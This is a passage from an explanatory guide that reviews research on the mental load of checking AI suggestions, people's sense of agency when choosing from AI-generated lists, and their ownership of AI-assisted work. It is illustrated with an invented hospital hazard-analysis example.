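Professionals who are accountable for AI output describe checking it as heavy work. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. Seven of the ten engineers described a heavier mental load. One of them went through results "line by line" because he was accountable for them, and felt he worked harder with AI than without it. Another said the work would be "a lot faster" if engineers were not responsible for the code. The participants were volunteers at one company that builds software for public health and taxation, where failures can have serious consequences, and nobody measured their mental load. Still, their accounts give a plausible reason why AI saves less time in professional work than a demonstration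 would suggest.

Good suggestions can also take more effort to judge than poor ones. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with interviewing experience held three practice interviews by video, two of them with an AI that suggested follow-up questions or keywords. They could dismiss a poor suggestion at a glance, but they had to compare a good one with the question they were about to ask while the other person was still talking. One interviewer said of the suggestions that "the better it is, the higher the mental workload". Some kept wondering about good suggestions they had turned down.

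On a questionnaire that included the NASA-TLX, load did not differ reliably between the interviews with and without AI. The two findings can both be right, because the questionnaire covered the whole interview and the AI also made parts of it easier, for instance by reminding people of points they had forgotten. Eighteen people are also too few to detect a small difference, and everyone did the interview without AI first, when they were freshest and least practised.

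Unlike an interviewer, an analyst can pause over a suggested item, but some items are still harder to reject than others. Suppose, in an invented example, that an absurd item takes 1 minute to reject and a plausible one takes 8 minutes to settle. Checking a list of 9 absurd items and 11 plausible ones then takes 97 minutes. If a better model replaces the absurd items with plausible ones that are still wrong, checking takes 160 minutes and the analyst gains no more sound items. Better models should also propose more sound items, which would make up for some of the extra time. But an analyst who plans around last year's checking times may not set aside enough time.

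Judging suggestions from several places at once may be even harder. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, studied 22 employees of the software company SAP, most of them developers, as they did short tasks with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that can suggest code at the cursor or answer questions in a chat window. People who used only one of these features reported a lower workload than people without AI. People who used both on the same task did not, and they reported a higher workload than people who used only suggestions at the cursor. The researchers suggest that switching between the two adds load. However, the developers chose how to work, and someone who turns to a second kind of help is often already stuck, so difficulty with the task may have led them to use both.

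Between the two test sessions, the same people logged 445 tasks from their ordinary work and used AI on 120 of them. They rated the tasks with AI as more mentally demanding, possibly because they used AI for harder tasks, and also felt more productive on them. The study did not time the checking itself, so it supports only the modest precaution that the analyst finish judging the candidates from one source before opening another.

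The order of checking also matters. The invented reviewer who accepts twice as many unsound items when tired should not judge potentially fatal failures late in the day. The analyst can sort the candidates by how much harm they could do, check the worst first, and leave spelling mistakes for last.

### Prompts that force a pause

One response to hurried checking is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step people must complete before they can continue. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the steps less.

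Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises on 214 people who reviewed AI writing, such as a summary of product reviews. For each of five tasks, the AI produced a plan and then a draft that followed it. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and the draft.

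The prompts did not reliably change overall mental load, which should ease concerns that pausing will exhaust people. The evidence that they improved checking is weaker. People with the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work less often than people with the what-if prompt, but not reliably less often than people with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues still conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance.

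A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In the unadjusted percentages, people with the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those with both prompts, no prompt and the what-if prompt. The adjusted model reverses this order, and puts the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt at 0.45 times the odds with no prompt. It also reverses the result for the tasks, so that people appear to do better on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones. Both reversals would occur if the model had estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback instead. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the 0.45 would be evidence in favour of the assumptions prompt. The experiment doesn't settle whether either prompt is better than none.

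The researchers interviewed 12 other people, one of whom gave an example of a useful pause. This person had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the software asked what the AI had assumed, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that it relied on information that wasn't in the source material.

The analyst can do the same without any software by asking what must be true for each plausible candidate to happen. For the duplicate order, the software must resend the order without asking, the pharmacy system must accept two identical orders, and the nurse must have no reason to notice. Each of these conditions is easier to test than the whole scenario, and if one is false, the candidate fails. Doing this for all twenty items would be tedious, and the analyst would soon start answering automatically, so they should save it for items that would cause serious harm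 or that they are about to accept without a test.

### What the list leaves out

The model's list can also leave out real failures. Suppose the hospital in the invented example has eight real failures and the model listed only five. The careful reviewer keeps 4.5 of those five, which is 90% of the sound items on the list but only 56% of the failures in the hospital. Even a perfect reviewer who relied on the list alone would end with 63%. Neither d′ nor c measures this loss, because both describe judgements about items that someone has suggested.

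A list can also make people worse at finding what is not on it. Before chatbots were in common use, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians, 14 of them still at medical school. They marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each one to a label from a vocabulary of over 400,000, which everyone could search in full. One group worked without suggestions, and another saw ten suggested labels for each term. A third group saw the same suggestions, except that the researchers had removed the right label from a quarter of the less obvious cases.

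The suggestions mostly helped. People labelled a term in 3 seconds with them, compared with 6 seconds without, and quickly learned when to distrust them. For terms the software regularly failed on, they did their own search more than 80% of the time.

When the right label was missing from a list where people could reasonably expect to find it, they searched only 73% of the time. They identified and correctly labelled 53% of these terms, compared with 76% for both the people with full suggestions and the people with none, so in these cases an incomplete list was worse than no list. Some people accepted a similar label, such as "ultrasonography" for a heart scan whose proper label was "echocardiogram". Others concluded that no label existed.

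In a second stage, the software marked many of the terms before the clinicians began. The clinicians corrected wrong labels, but were more hesitant about terms the software should not have marked, and they added fewer terms of their own. In a survey afterwards, they said they had been thorough. Each group had only three to five people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The software was also far weaker than a current model, but a stronger model could make the problem worse, because people will more often expect its list to be complete.

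The analyst will look for gaps in the table's empty rows anyway. A row where the model has supplied six good candidates about entering orders is riskier because it looks finished. The analyst should therefore spend a few minutes on the full rows too, with the model's items covered up.

Covering up the AI's suggestions matters because an idea on the screen can displace one that is still forming. An interviewer in the study by Liu and colleagues said that the AI's suggestion could "paint over" her own line of questioning. The analyst's own list protects against this only if it stays separate. A tester at the company that Alami and colleagues studied tries to solve a problem herself before consulting the AI, to keep her ability to reason independently.

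### Searching outside the list

In the usability study, the two models together found 33 of the 72 real problems that the four inspectors had reported, so they missed more than half. They also found 55 real problems that none of the inspectors had reported. Of the combined 127, the inspectors found 72 and the models found 88. The two models had only 18 real problems in common, so asking a second model may be worthwhile, although each extra source adds its own false alarms.

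Four human inspectors also differed, each finding between 22% and 47% of the problems they found together. A colleague who lists failures without seeing the analyst's table is likely to add something new, and probably more than one who reads the table first.

Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one search finds A real items and another finds B, with M in common. The second search then finds M of the first one's A items. If it finds the same share of all real items, B is M/A of the total, so the total is about A × B / M. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice. In the usability study, the inspectors found 72 items and the models found 88, with 33 in common, which gives about 190 real problems. Roughly 65 of them would have been missed by both the inspectors and the models.

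That figure is unreliable because the method assumes that each search is equally likely to find every item. If some items are easy and both searches find them, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If each searcher has a speciality, as the inspectors and the models may well have, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Small numbers make the estimate even less reliable. If the analyst's own list has four real failures and the model's has five, an overlap of three suggests that about seven exist, while an overlap of two suggests ten. So the analyst should use the method only as a warning. If the two lists barely overlap, many failures probably remain, and it is too early to close the table.

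The estimate also requires searches that did not influence each other. The analyst has already shown the model their list and asked for gaps, so they need to start a new conversation and give the model only the description of the system. This takes a few minutes, and they need to check the new list only where it differs from the table.

Another useful search starts with the possible harms to a patient. The analyst lists them (the wrong drug, the wrong dose, two doses, no dose, a late dose) and asks how the new system could allow each one. Considering a late dose leads fairly directly to orders that wait overnight for a pharmacist. A check of the software's screens would miss this failure because every screen would be working correctly.

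### A colleague's second check

The analyst cannot work out their own H and F from a finished list, because that would require knowing which items are sound. A colleague can get some idea by repeating a few of the checks. The colleague should choose the items at random, since the analyst would tend to offer the ones with the best evidence. If four in ten items on a long list are unsound, five random checks will find at least one about 92% of the time. If only one in ten is unsound, five checks will find one about 41% of the time, so finding none is reassuring but not conclusive.

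The analyst should keep the rejected items, each with a short reason, so that the colleague can check some of them. Otherwise nobody will find out if the analyst has been dropping sound candidates. The reason should be one that the colleague can confirm in a minute, such as "The billing link does not exist in the new system". If the only reason is "Unlikely" and the harm would be serious, the item should go back on the list until someone has tested it.

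## Feeling in control while choosing from a list

The analyst makes dozens of decisions about the hazard list before it goes to the committee. But the model wrote many of the items, and the analyst judged them while holding several facts in mind. Psychologists have studied whether choosing from a set that somebody else provides feels like deciding, and whether mental load weakens that feeling, mostly with participants who were pressing keys.

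### More keys, more agency

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to press a key whenever they liked, and played a tone 200 milliseconds after each press. Participants had to press one particular key in some blocks of trials, and could choose among three or seven keys in others. Every key produced the same tone. Participants used a rotating clock to report when the press or the tone occurred, which is the usual test of intentional binding.

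The published averages imply that the gap between press and tone seemed about 12 milliseconds shorter with one key, 30 with three and 67 with seven for the 23 people whose data the researchers used. Only the difference between seven keys and one was statistically reliable.

The steady rise is also less convincing than it looks. When a tone followed, people placed the press 11 to 13 milliseconds too early, however many keys they had. In the baselines, where no tone followed, they placed it 58 milliseconds too early with seven keys and 19 with three. This baseline difference accounts for the whole advantage of seven keys over three, and it may only mean that a press is harder to time when someone has just picked it from a larger set.

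Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, also varied whether the result matched the action. People pressed a key pointing left, right, up or down, and an arrow then appeared on the screen. Half the time it pointed the same way as the key. People had between one and four keys to choose from. In one part of the experiment, the 22 people in the analysis estimated the delay between the key press and the arrow, where a shorter estimate means stronger binding. In another, they rated their control over the arrow from 1 to 6.

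| Keys allowed | Estimated delay (ms) | Control when the arrow matched | Control when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 4.16 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 419 | 4.24 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 413 | 4.48 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 407 | 4.72 | 3.02 |

Having four keys instead of one raised the control rating by 0.56 points when the arrow matched and by 0.52 when it did not. The effects of choice and matching were additive, although Barlas and Kopp had expected choice to matter more when the result was wrong. A matching arrow also strengthened binding slightly and raised the control rating by 1.6 points, about three times as much as the extra keys did.

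So a result that looks right can make people feel more in control than having a choice does. If the same is true of lists, an analyst who sees twelve fluent candidates that look like what they asked for could feel strongly in control before deciding anything.

### Whether load weakens the feeling

Hon and colleagues asked people to remember two or six letters while they did a task and rated their agency. People felt less agency with six letters, according to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of this research by Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026). In a similar experiment by Howard and colleagues, a heavier memory load weakened binding. Nezu and colleagues warn that these results do not show that working memory itself is responsible, because remembering letters also takes attention away from the main task and can change how people approach it.

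The effect of mental load on people's sense of control also depends on whether they have a goal. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2016), in *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency*, had 18 students steer a moving dot for ten seconds while remembering either three or seven digits. When the students could move the dot wherever they liked, their average control rating fell from 5.87 out of 9 with three digits to 5.49 with seven. When they had to steer it into a square as often as possible, the number of digits made no detectable difference to their ratings.

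Wen and colleagues suggest that people without a goal judge their control by comparing each turn of the dot with the turn they intended, which takes attention, while people with a goal can judge it by whether they succeed. The extra digits in this task didn't reduce how often the dot reached the square, so they shouldn't have reduced a feeling of control based on success.

*The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* (Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues, 2020) found a small effect in the opposite direction. People saw a row of digits such as 22222 or 33233 and pressed the key for the middle one. Mixed rows were harder because the surrounding digits corresponded to a different key. A coloured circle appeared 0.5 to 1.25 seconds after the key press. In an experiment with 60 people, harder rows did not change binding. In a second, with 58 people in the analysis, participants rated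 how far they felt they had caused the circle. In an analysis that compared blocks of mostly easy rows with blocks of mostly hard ones, the average rating was 5.64 out of 9 after a hard row and 5.46 after an easy one. The difference was not reliable when the researchers pooled all the blocks.

They had predicted lower agency on hard rows, partly because Sidarus and Haggard had found it in a similar task. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

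- **The question.** Van den Bussche and colleagues asked whether people had *caused* the circle, and Sidarus and Haggard asked how much *control* people felt over it. Someone who gets a confusing row right may feel they really did cause the result, and also that the process was a struggle.
- **The delay.** The earlier studies used delays of half a second or less. A longer wait may give people time to see a hard row as an achievement.
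- **The kind of effort.** Remembering letters competes with the task, whereas a confusing row is part of the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rows used by Sidarus and Haggard were part of the task too.
- **The amount of effort.** People reported the same effort after blocks of mostly hard rows as after blocks of mostly easy ones, so the researchers doubt that they really varied it.

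Van den Bussche and colleagues considered another explanation: effort raises agency when people expect it and lowers it when they don't. Their data offered little support for this, because blocks full of hard rows did not raise the ratings.

The most consistent finding is that an unrelated burden can reduce how much control people feel, though only modestly. By comparison, when Wen and colleagues lengthened the dot's response time from 100 to 700 milliseconds, ratings of control fell from 6.91 to 3.97. A ringing phone probably weakens the analyst's feeling of control more than a difficult candidate does, because studies of difficulty in the choice itself have found effects in both directions.

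### From key presses to a hazard list

The key-press studies don't establish that a longer list of suggestions makes a professional feel more in control, because that conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which don't hold.

Pressing the left key in a laboratory task does not mean adopting somebody's idea, whereas an AI-generated candidate comes with a cause, a harm and a wording that the model generated. Greater assistance also seems to weaken the sense of agency. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe an earlier experiment in which a little computer assistance left the sense of agency intact, but a lot lowered it even when it helped people reach their goal. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (2026) cites research in which people whose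 role was to edit AI output felt less control.

Barlas and Obhi also made all seven keys produce the same tone, so people could choose freely only because the choice made no difference. The analyst's candidates differ, and evidence should settle most of them. If a test shows that the software does file duplicate orders, the analyst has only one sensible decision and can make it without feeling pushed. When candidates are hard to tell apart, as with three versions of the similar-names problem, a longer list may even weaken the feeling of control. Barlas and Kopp cite many studies in which people felt less control when selecting an action took more effort.

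Participants in the laboratory could choose only from a fixed set of keys, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone pressed a different one. An analyst can always add a failure that the model missed. Experiments with a fixed set of keys cannot measure that freedom, and analysts lose it in practice if they never look beyond the list.

The results came within a second. A committee may take a week to respond to a hazard list, and nobody may ever learn whether a rejected candidate was a real hazard. The immediate feeling of having caused something is unlikely to last that long, so the analyst has to rely on a later judgement.

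Didion and colleagues studied how feeling agency differs from judging that one has it when a computer acts on a person's behalf. In their first experiment, people pressed a key, the computer responded with a spoken command, and an outcome followed. The second used a game to make the outcome meaningful to players. Binding indicated that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome. When asked, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Asking a model for candidates resembles this setup much more than it resembles choosing among seven identical keys.

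A longer list does not give the analyst more options in each decision. Whether the list has five items or fifty, they can keep, reword or reject each candidate, or leave it open. If the key-press results carry over at all, they support giving people more ways to respond to each candidate, rather than more candidates. Software that offers only "accept" and "reject" would be like having fewer keys.

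### Agency over the decision itself

Kong thinks researchers have neglected *decision-level agency*, the experience of originating one's own decision and committing to it. The key-press studies don't measure this kind of agency, which can occur without any movement, for instance when someone decides to leave a candidate off the list.

Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave measures of their agency over outcomes unchanged. To test this, researchers could have people silently choose between two options, sometimes alone and sometimes after an AI has strongly recommended one. Because people would still carry out the choice and see its effect, they should feel just as strongly that they caused the result, but less sure that the decision began with them. An analyst who sends a list could similarly be certain that they sent it but unsure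 whether they really made the decision.

Kong leaves testing the prediction to future research. Ma and colleagues found that decision agency stayed steady in their negotiation experiment, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because they asked about control over how the work proceeded, and Kong means authorship of the decision. Kong cites one experiment that makes the general idea more plausible. People who believed that a particular thought had triggered a sound reported about as much agency as people who believed a movement had triggered it.

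### What journalists would hand over

Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, asked professionals directly which decisions they wanted to keep. They interviewed 20 science journalists, all current or former freelancers, about writing pitches, the short proposals that journalists send to editors to sell a story. Each journalist saw mock-ups of four AI tools in random order:

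| Tool | What it would do | Who starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch Assist | Find information, suggest ideas, write and comment in an open chat | The journalist |
| Pitch Refine | Help with set steps, such as improving the opening paragraph | The journalist |
| Pitch Critic | Comment on a draft, using standard criteria or the journalist's own | The tool |
| Pitch Suggest | Match the journalist's interests to magazines and write a complete pitch | The tool |

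The journalists mostly separated doing a task from deciding about it. They were glad to let AI search for magazines, studies and possible interviewees, as long as they chose what to use. They also welcomed comments on accuracy, clarity and bias that they could accept or dismiss one at a time. Most resisted letting AI supply the central idea or write the text, because they did much of their thinking while writing. Half ranked Pitch Critic first. Five chose Pitch Suggest, but because it could find openings at magazines, not because of its drafts.

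Participants disagreed about whether they felt in control when choosing among AI ideas. One compared the ideas to ingredients gathered on a walk and said, "I ultimately am the chef of that recipe." Another said that once the tool had supplied an angle, "you don't see it in any other way", and that an idea from a machine seemed more objective than one on a whiteboard. Several worried about getting AI ideas before they had developed any of their own, which is consistent with the timing experiments in the second section.

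Searching and deciding are hard to separate. Some journalists wanted the model to name experts to interview, but others wanted only the types of expert, because the model might keep suggesting white men and because they considered diversity while choosing whom to call. A model that searches old incident reports for the analyst also influences the analyst's decision, since it determines which incidents the analyst will see.

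The study is limited because nobody used a working tool, so the journalists could only describe how they expected to feel. Some said they would accept AI drafts when exhausted, short of money or afraid of rejection. Freelancers also sell a distinctive voice, which a patient-safety committee does not need. The lesson for the analyst is to decide in advance which judgements to keep, such as what counts as a serious hazard, and to hand over searching and wording more freely.

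### When felt and actual control part

Felt and actual control can part in either direction, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) points out.

The writers in *Reactive Writers* felt more in control than they were. They wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a tool that the researchers had secretly instructed to take one side. In interviews, 19 writers watched replays of their sessions. They said they had felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and they had not noticed the tool's influence. But the tool often suggested ideas before the writers had finished thinking of their own, and the writers then developed the tool's ideas. Across 1,291 sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

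Some of that link may have a harmless explanation, since the tool continued whatever the writer had begun and might have suggested topics the writer would have covered anyway. The interviews still show why being able to edit is a poor guide to control, because a person can be free to change every sentence and still have let the tool determine the subject. They also suggest a problem with Kong's proposed test, because people who don't notice where an idea came from may still rate their decision-level agency as high when the tool's influence is strongest.

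Performing well can also make people overestimate their control. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people felt more agency when they performed well, even though the researchers had weakened their actual control.

People can also feel less control than they have. In the version of Wen and colleagues' experiment without a goal, the dot responded to the keys just as reliably when people were remembering seven digits as when they were remembering three, but they felt less in control of it with seven. In Didion and colleagues' experiments, people who instructed a computer caused the final outcome, but the binding results showed no evidence that they felt they had.

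Two invented analysts show the same split in professional work. One spends an enjoyable hour debating twelve candidates, keeps nine and feels thoroughly in charge, but would have kept nine of any other twelve that were equally plausible and equally unsupported. The other, tired and working through a fixed procedure, tests each candidate, keeps the ones that pass and feels like a clerk. This second analyst has far more actual control over the list, because the tests would have removed three false candidates if the model had added them, and the analyst's own search would probably have found the duplicate order if the model had left it out.

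### Habits that keep the choice one's own

Few studies have tested working habits for their effect on control, so most of the following advice rests on argument.

The analyst can write the criteria for keeping a candidate before reading any. For the hospital list, the criteria might be that the new system allows the failure, that the failure could harm a patient, and that the committee could do something about it. Without criteria, the analyst tends to base their idea of a good candidate on the first few. The support for this argument is only indirect. In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, people who took a position before getting full AI help later checked AI writing faster, but the experiment did not measure their control over a choice. Journalists liked setting their own criteria in Pitch Critic, but that only shows a preference. If reading a candidate makes it clear that a criterion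 is wrong, the analyst should change the criterion openly and recheck the candidates they have already rejected.

Some laboratory evidence supports making specific requests. Didion and colleagues found that people judged themselves responsible for an outcome when their instruction was specific and the outcome meaningful. "What happens to an order if the ward loses its connection before the server confirms it?" is therefore a better request than "List software failures". The evidence concerns people's judgement of what they caused, not their actual control. The analyst also still needs a question for each row of the table.

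Recording a reason for each rejected item, for a colleague to read, may also protect the analyst's own choice, because the analyst has to find a reason before writing it down. Only argument supports this. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that encourage people to reflect on their actions, but they did not test any. The habit could also lead a tired analyst to accept more candidates if rejecting one requires a sentence and accepting one requires only a click. Each candidate that the analyst keeps should therefore need a reason too, preferably the test or document that convinced them.

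It also helps to keep as little as possible in memory while choosing. The analyst can write down the conditions for the duplicate order instead of remembering them, and put the phone away. The experiments with letters and digits suggest that this protects the feeling of control, though the effect was small and the tasks were simple. It is a fairly safe inference that this also protects actual control, because a forgotten condition can't influence the decision.

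Before closing the list, the analyst can pick a few of the model's candidates that they kept and ask what finding would have made them reject each one. If they can't name such a finding for a candidate, they should reopen it. This addresses actual control, because if no finding could have changed the analyst's mind, the model's suggestion determined the outcome. No experiment has established that this check works.

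## Owning the result and answering for it

The hazard list goes to the patient-safety committee under the analyst's name, so the analyst has to defend it whether or not it feels like their own work. That feeling still matters, because people tend to do less with work they don't regard as theirs. Experiments on stories, product ideas and personal goals have measured how much of their sense of ownership people lose when AI supplies the content, and which ways of working preserve it.

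### The three routes to ownership

The three routes to ownership named in the first section (control, close knowledge and investment of oneself) come from a theory by Pierce and colleagues. The analyst controls the hazard list by deciding what goes in and how to word each item. They know it closely if they have traced what happens to an order when the network fails and could redraw the steps from memory. They invest themselves by putting time, effort and ideas into the list.

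A generated list reduces the analyst's investment in the work most, because the model has already generated and worded the items. The analyst also misses the knowledge gained by working something out, although checking the list can supply much of it later. Control falls least, since the analyst can still reject or rewrite anything. That would explain why ownership fell in the negotiation experiment while decision agency held steady.

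*Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) found a wider loss. In the study, 138 people did a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant reported less control, less investment and less knowledge of the text. They also felt less ownership of it, which statistically explained why they felt less responsible for it. An assistant that writes running text probably leaves people less to choose than a list of separate items does, but the analyst shouldn't assume that people always keep control.

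Close knowledge seems to matter a lot for responsibility. For Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 52 people completed a survey about a recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Many respondents disowned work that they had merely approved. One had been "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Another understood little of the code that AI had written and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it, since "I don't even feel responsible for it". (Most respondents were heavy AI users from the researchers' own circles, so the survey is better at suggesting reasons than at measuring how common they are.)

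People can own work that they lack the skill to produce. Of the respondents, 42% were sure they could have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw, and AI let them make the pictures they had already imagined. Others said bad output helped because disagreeing with it showed them what they wanted. An analyst who rejects the candidate about the billing link might similarly realise that nobody has listed which links the new system does have.

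### Longer requests and harder work

People can begin to invest in a result when they write the prompt. Joshi and Vogel had found that people feel more ownership of an AI-written story if they write a longer prompt for it. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), they tested two interfaces meant to encourage longer prompts. Both let people submit prompts of at least 150 words immediately. For shorter prompts, one interface made people hold down the submit button for up to a minute, and the other made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times.

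In the first experiment, 29 people used an ordinary interface and then the two slower ones. In the second, 30 other people did the same with AI suggestions added. When they stopped typing for a second, the software showed a question about what else the prompt could cover, such as how the characters' relationship affects the story. The table gives medians, with mental demand and ownership on scales from 0 to 100.

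| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without suggestions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Mental demand | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Ownership | 28.3 | 41 | 47.5 |
| **With suggestions** | | | |
| Suggestions seen | 4.5 | 22 | 23 |
| Words in the prompt | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Mental demand | 10 | 36 | 30.5 |
| Ownership | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

In the second experiment, people who saw more suggestions reported more mental demand (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly more ownership (0.26). Pooling the three interfaces could produce both correlations even if the suggestions had no effect. Suggestions appeared only while people were not typing, and holding a button or moving a slider kept them from typing, so the slower interfaces showed about five times as many suggestions. Those interfaces had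 also raised mental demand and ownership in the first experiment, where nobody saw any suggestions.

Comparing the two experiments is a better test. On each interface, ownership did not differ reliably between people with and without suggestions. Median ownership was always higher with suggestions, though, and a modest effect is easy to miss with groups of about 30, so suggestions may increase ownership a little. With the ordinary button, suggestions reliably increased mental demand.

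Ownership also rose more closely with mental demand (0.50 and 0.62 in the two experiments) than with the length of the prompt (0.28 and 0.37). Some of the work was pointless, because moving a slider 200 times adds nothing to a story. Yet one participant felt closer to the result because "I sort of had to work for it". (Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone used the ordinary interface first.)

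A writer interviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) told a story about this kind of effort. He said that in the 1950s, cooks felt that using ready-made pancake batter was cheating until the makers told them to add an egg, which the batter didn't need.

A token contribution would make the analyst feel better about the list without improving it. It is more useful to write a detailed request that describes when the pharmacy has staff, what wards do when the network fails and what has gone wrong before. Writing it makes the analyst think about the hospital and gives the model facts it needs. Effort doesn't fully explain ownership, though. *Support Or Substitution* (Freise and Moritz, 2026) found that ChatGPT improved people's problem-solving and lowered their sense of ownership without significantly changing mental demand.

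### Questions or suggestions

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared ways of sharing the work in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They recruited 502 people and analysed results from 486. Each person had to find a new use for a car feature, such as a camera or sensor.

One group worked alone, and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the model-led group, people wrote an idea of at most ten words and the model rewrote it. In the suggestion group, the model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one, but people wrote the final version themselves. In the question group, people got facts and analogies from the model to prompt new ideas, then questions about the idea they picked. Four innovation specialists from a car maker rated the results.

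| Average | Alone | Chatbot | Model-led | Suggestions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea quality | 2.68 | 2.70 | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.96 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.11 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Workload (0–100) | 57 | 50 | 41 | 58 | 60 |

The suggestion group is the closest to an analyst with a list of candidates, and it did poorly. People in it worked about as hard as people without AI, but their ideas were not reliably better. They felt much less ownership than people who worked alone, and not reliably more than people whose ideas the model rewrote. Questions saved no effort, but they led to reliably better ideas than working alone did, and to more ownership than either the chatbot or the model-led version.

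The researchers also read 20 conversations from each AI group. Among people given suggestions, 25% added nothing of their own and 55% added only minor details. Among people given questions, 60% developed their idea substantially and the other 40% went further and added something new. The ownership scale covered, among other things, whether people had contributed substantially to the content, so the lower ratings may partly be accurate reports of who did the work.

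Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with 640 people, who invented products for British students. Questions again preserved more ownership than a single rewrite by the model, by 0.49 standard deviations. In a new condition, people picked one of three AI suggestions, then chose between that and two more, and could refine the result. Their ownership was 1.33 standard deviations lower than with questions, which implies it was roughly 0.8 lower than with a single rewrite.

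People who work from lists of suggestions may not feel that the result is their own, even though they made a series of choices. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes one user of the paper's image and video tool who felt no ownership of the final product, because the tool had offered options at every step and the user no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted.

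People seem to feel more ownership of AI-assisted work when they start from their own ideas. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a study in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks like those in their jobs. People who used AI to work on their own ideas felt about as much ownership as those who wrote by hand, but people who copied and pasted AI text felt nearly 20% less. In *Between the Spark and the System* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, participants also felt more ownership when AI augmented their creative work than when it automated it.

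The analyst can therefore ask the model for questions instead of some of the candidates, such as "Who looks at an order at three in the morning?" Like hints, questions leave the analyst something to discover. They take more effort, so they suit the stages where a mistake could kill someone, while complete items are good enough for the login screen.

### What people do with work they don't own

A hazard list is useful only if somebody acts on it. The closest case researchers have tested is AI-written personal goals. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year. One group then wrote three goals of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three goals, which the person retyped word for word.

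The AI-written goals scored 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist for goals, which covers things like being specific and having a deadline, and people's own goals scored 3.70. But people rated their ownership of the AI-written goals at 4.19 out of 7, against 6.22 for goals they had written themselves, and felt less committed to them. Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident of success with the clearer AI goals, but they were less confident.

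Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned. Those who had written their own goals were more likely to say they had acted on at least two of them (72.8%, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals). They also remembered their goals more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them.

The effect is probably smaller for an analyst using a hazard list. Participants given AI-written goals could not choose, change or reject any of them, whereas an analyst can normally do all three with a list. Personal goals also express who someone wants to become, which a hazard list doesn't. Chi and colleagues calculate that lost ownership accounts for most of the fall in commitment and nearly all of the fall in confidence. However, participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and irritation at copying out a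 machine's sentences could have lowered them all.

The fall in commitment that accompanied lost ownership was about 55% larger for people with little confidence in their general abilities than for confident people. A junior analyst who turns to the model because they feel unsure may therefore lose the most commitment.

AI can help people with their goals without writing the goals for them. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that coached people on career goals. According to Chi and colleagues' summary, people made more progress over two weeks with the coach than with no support, but no more than with a written questionnaire that prompted the same reflection. The coach added a feeling of being accountable to someone.

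At the hospital, most of the people who have to act on the list did not write it. A ward manager who is handed a finished rule about night-time orders has had as little part in writing it as the people who retyped their goals had in writing theirs. The analyst could bring the manager the hazard and the evidence, and let the manager propose and word the remedy. Nobody has tested this with hazard lists, but it would take only a conversation.

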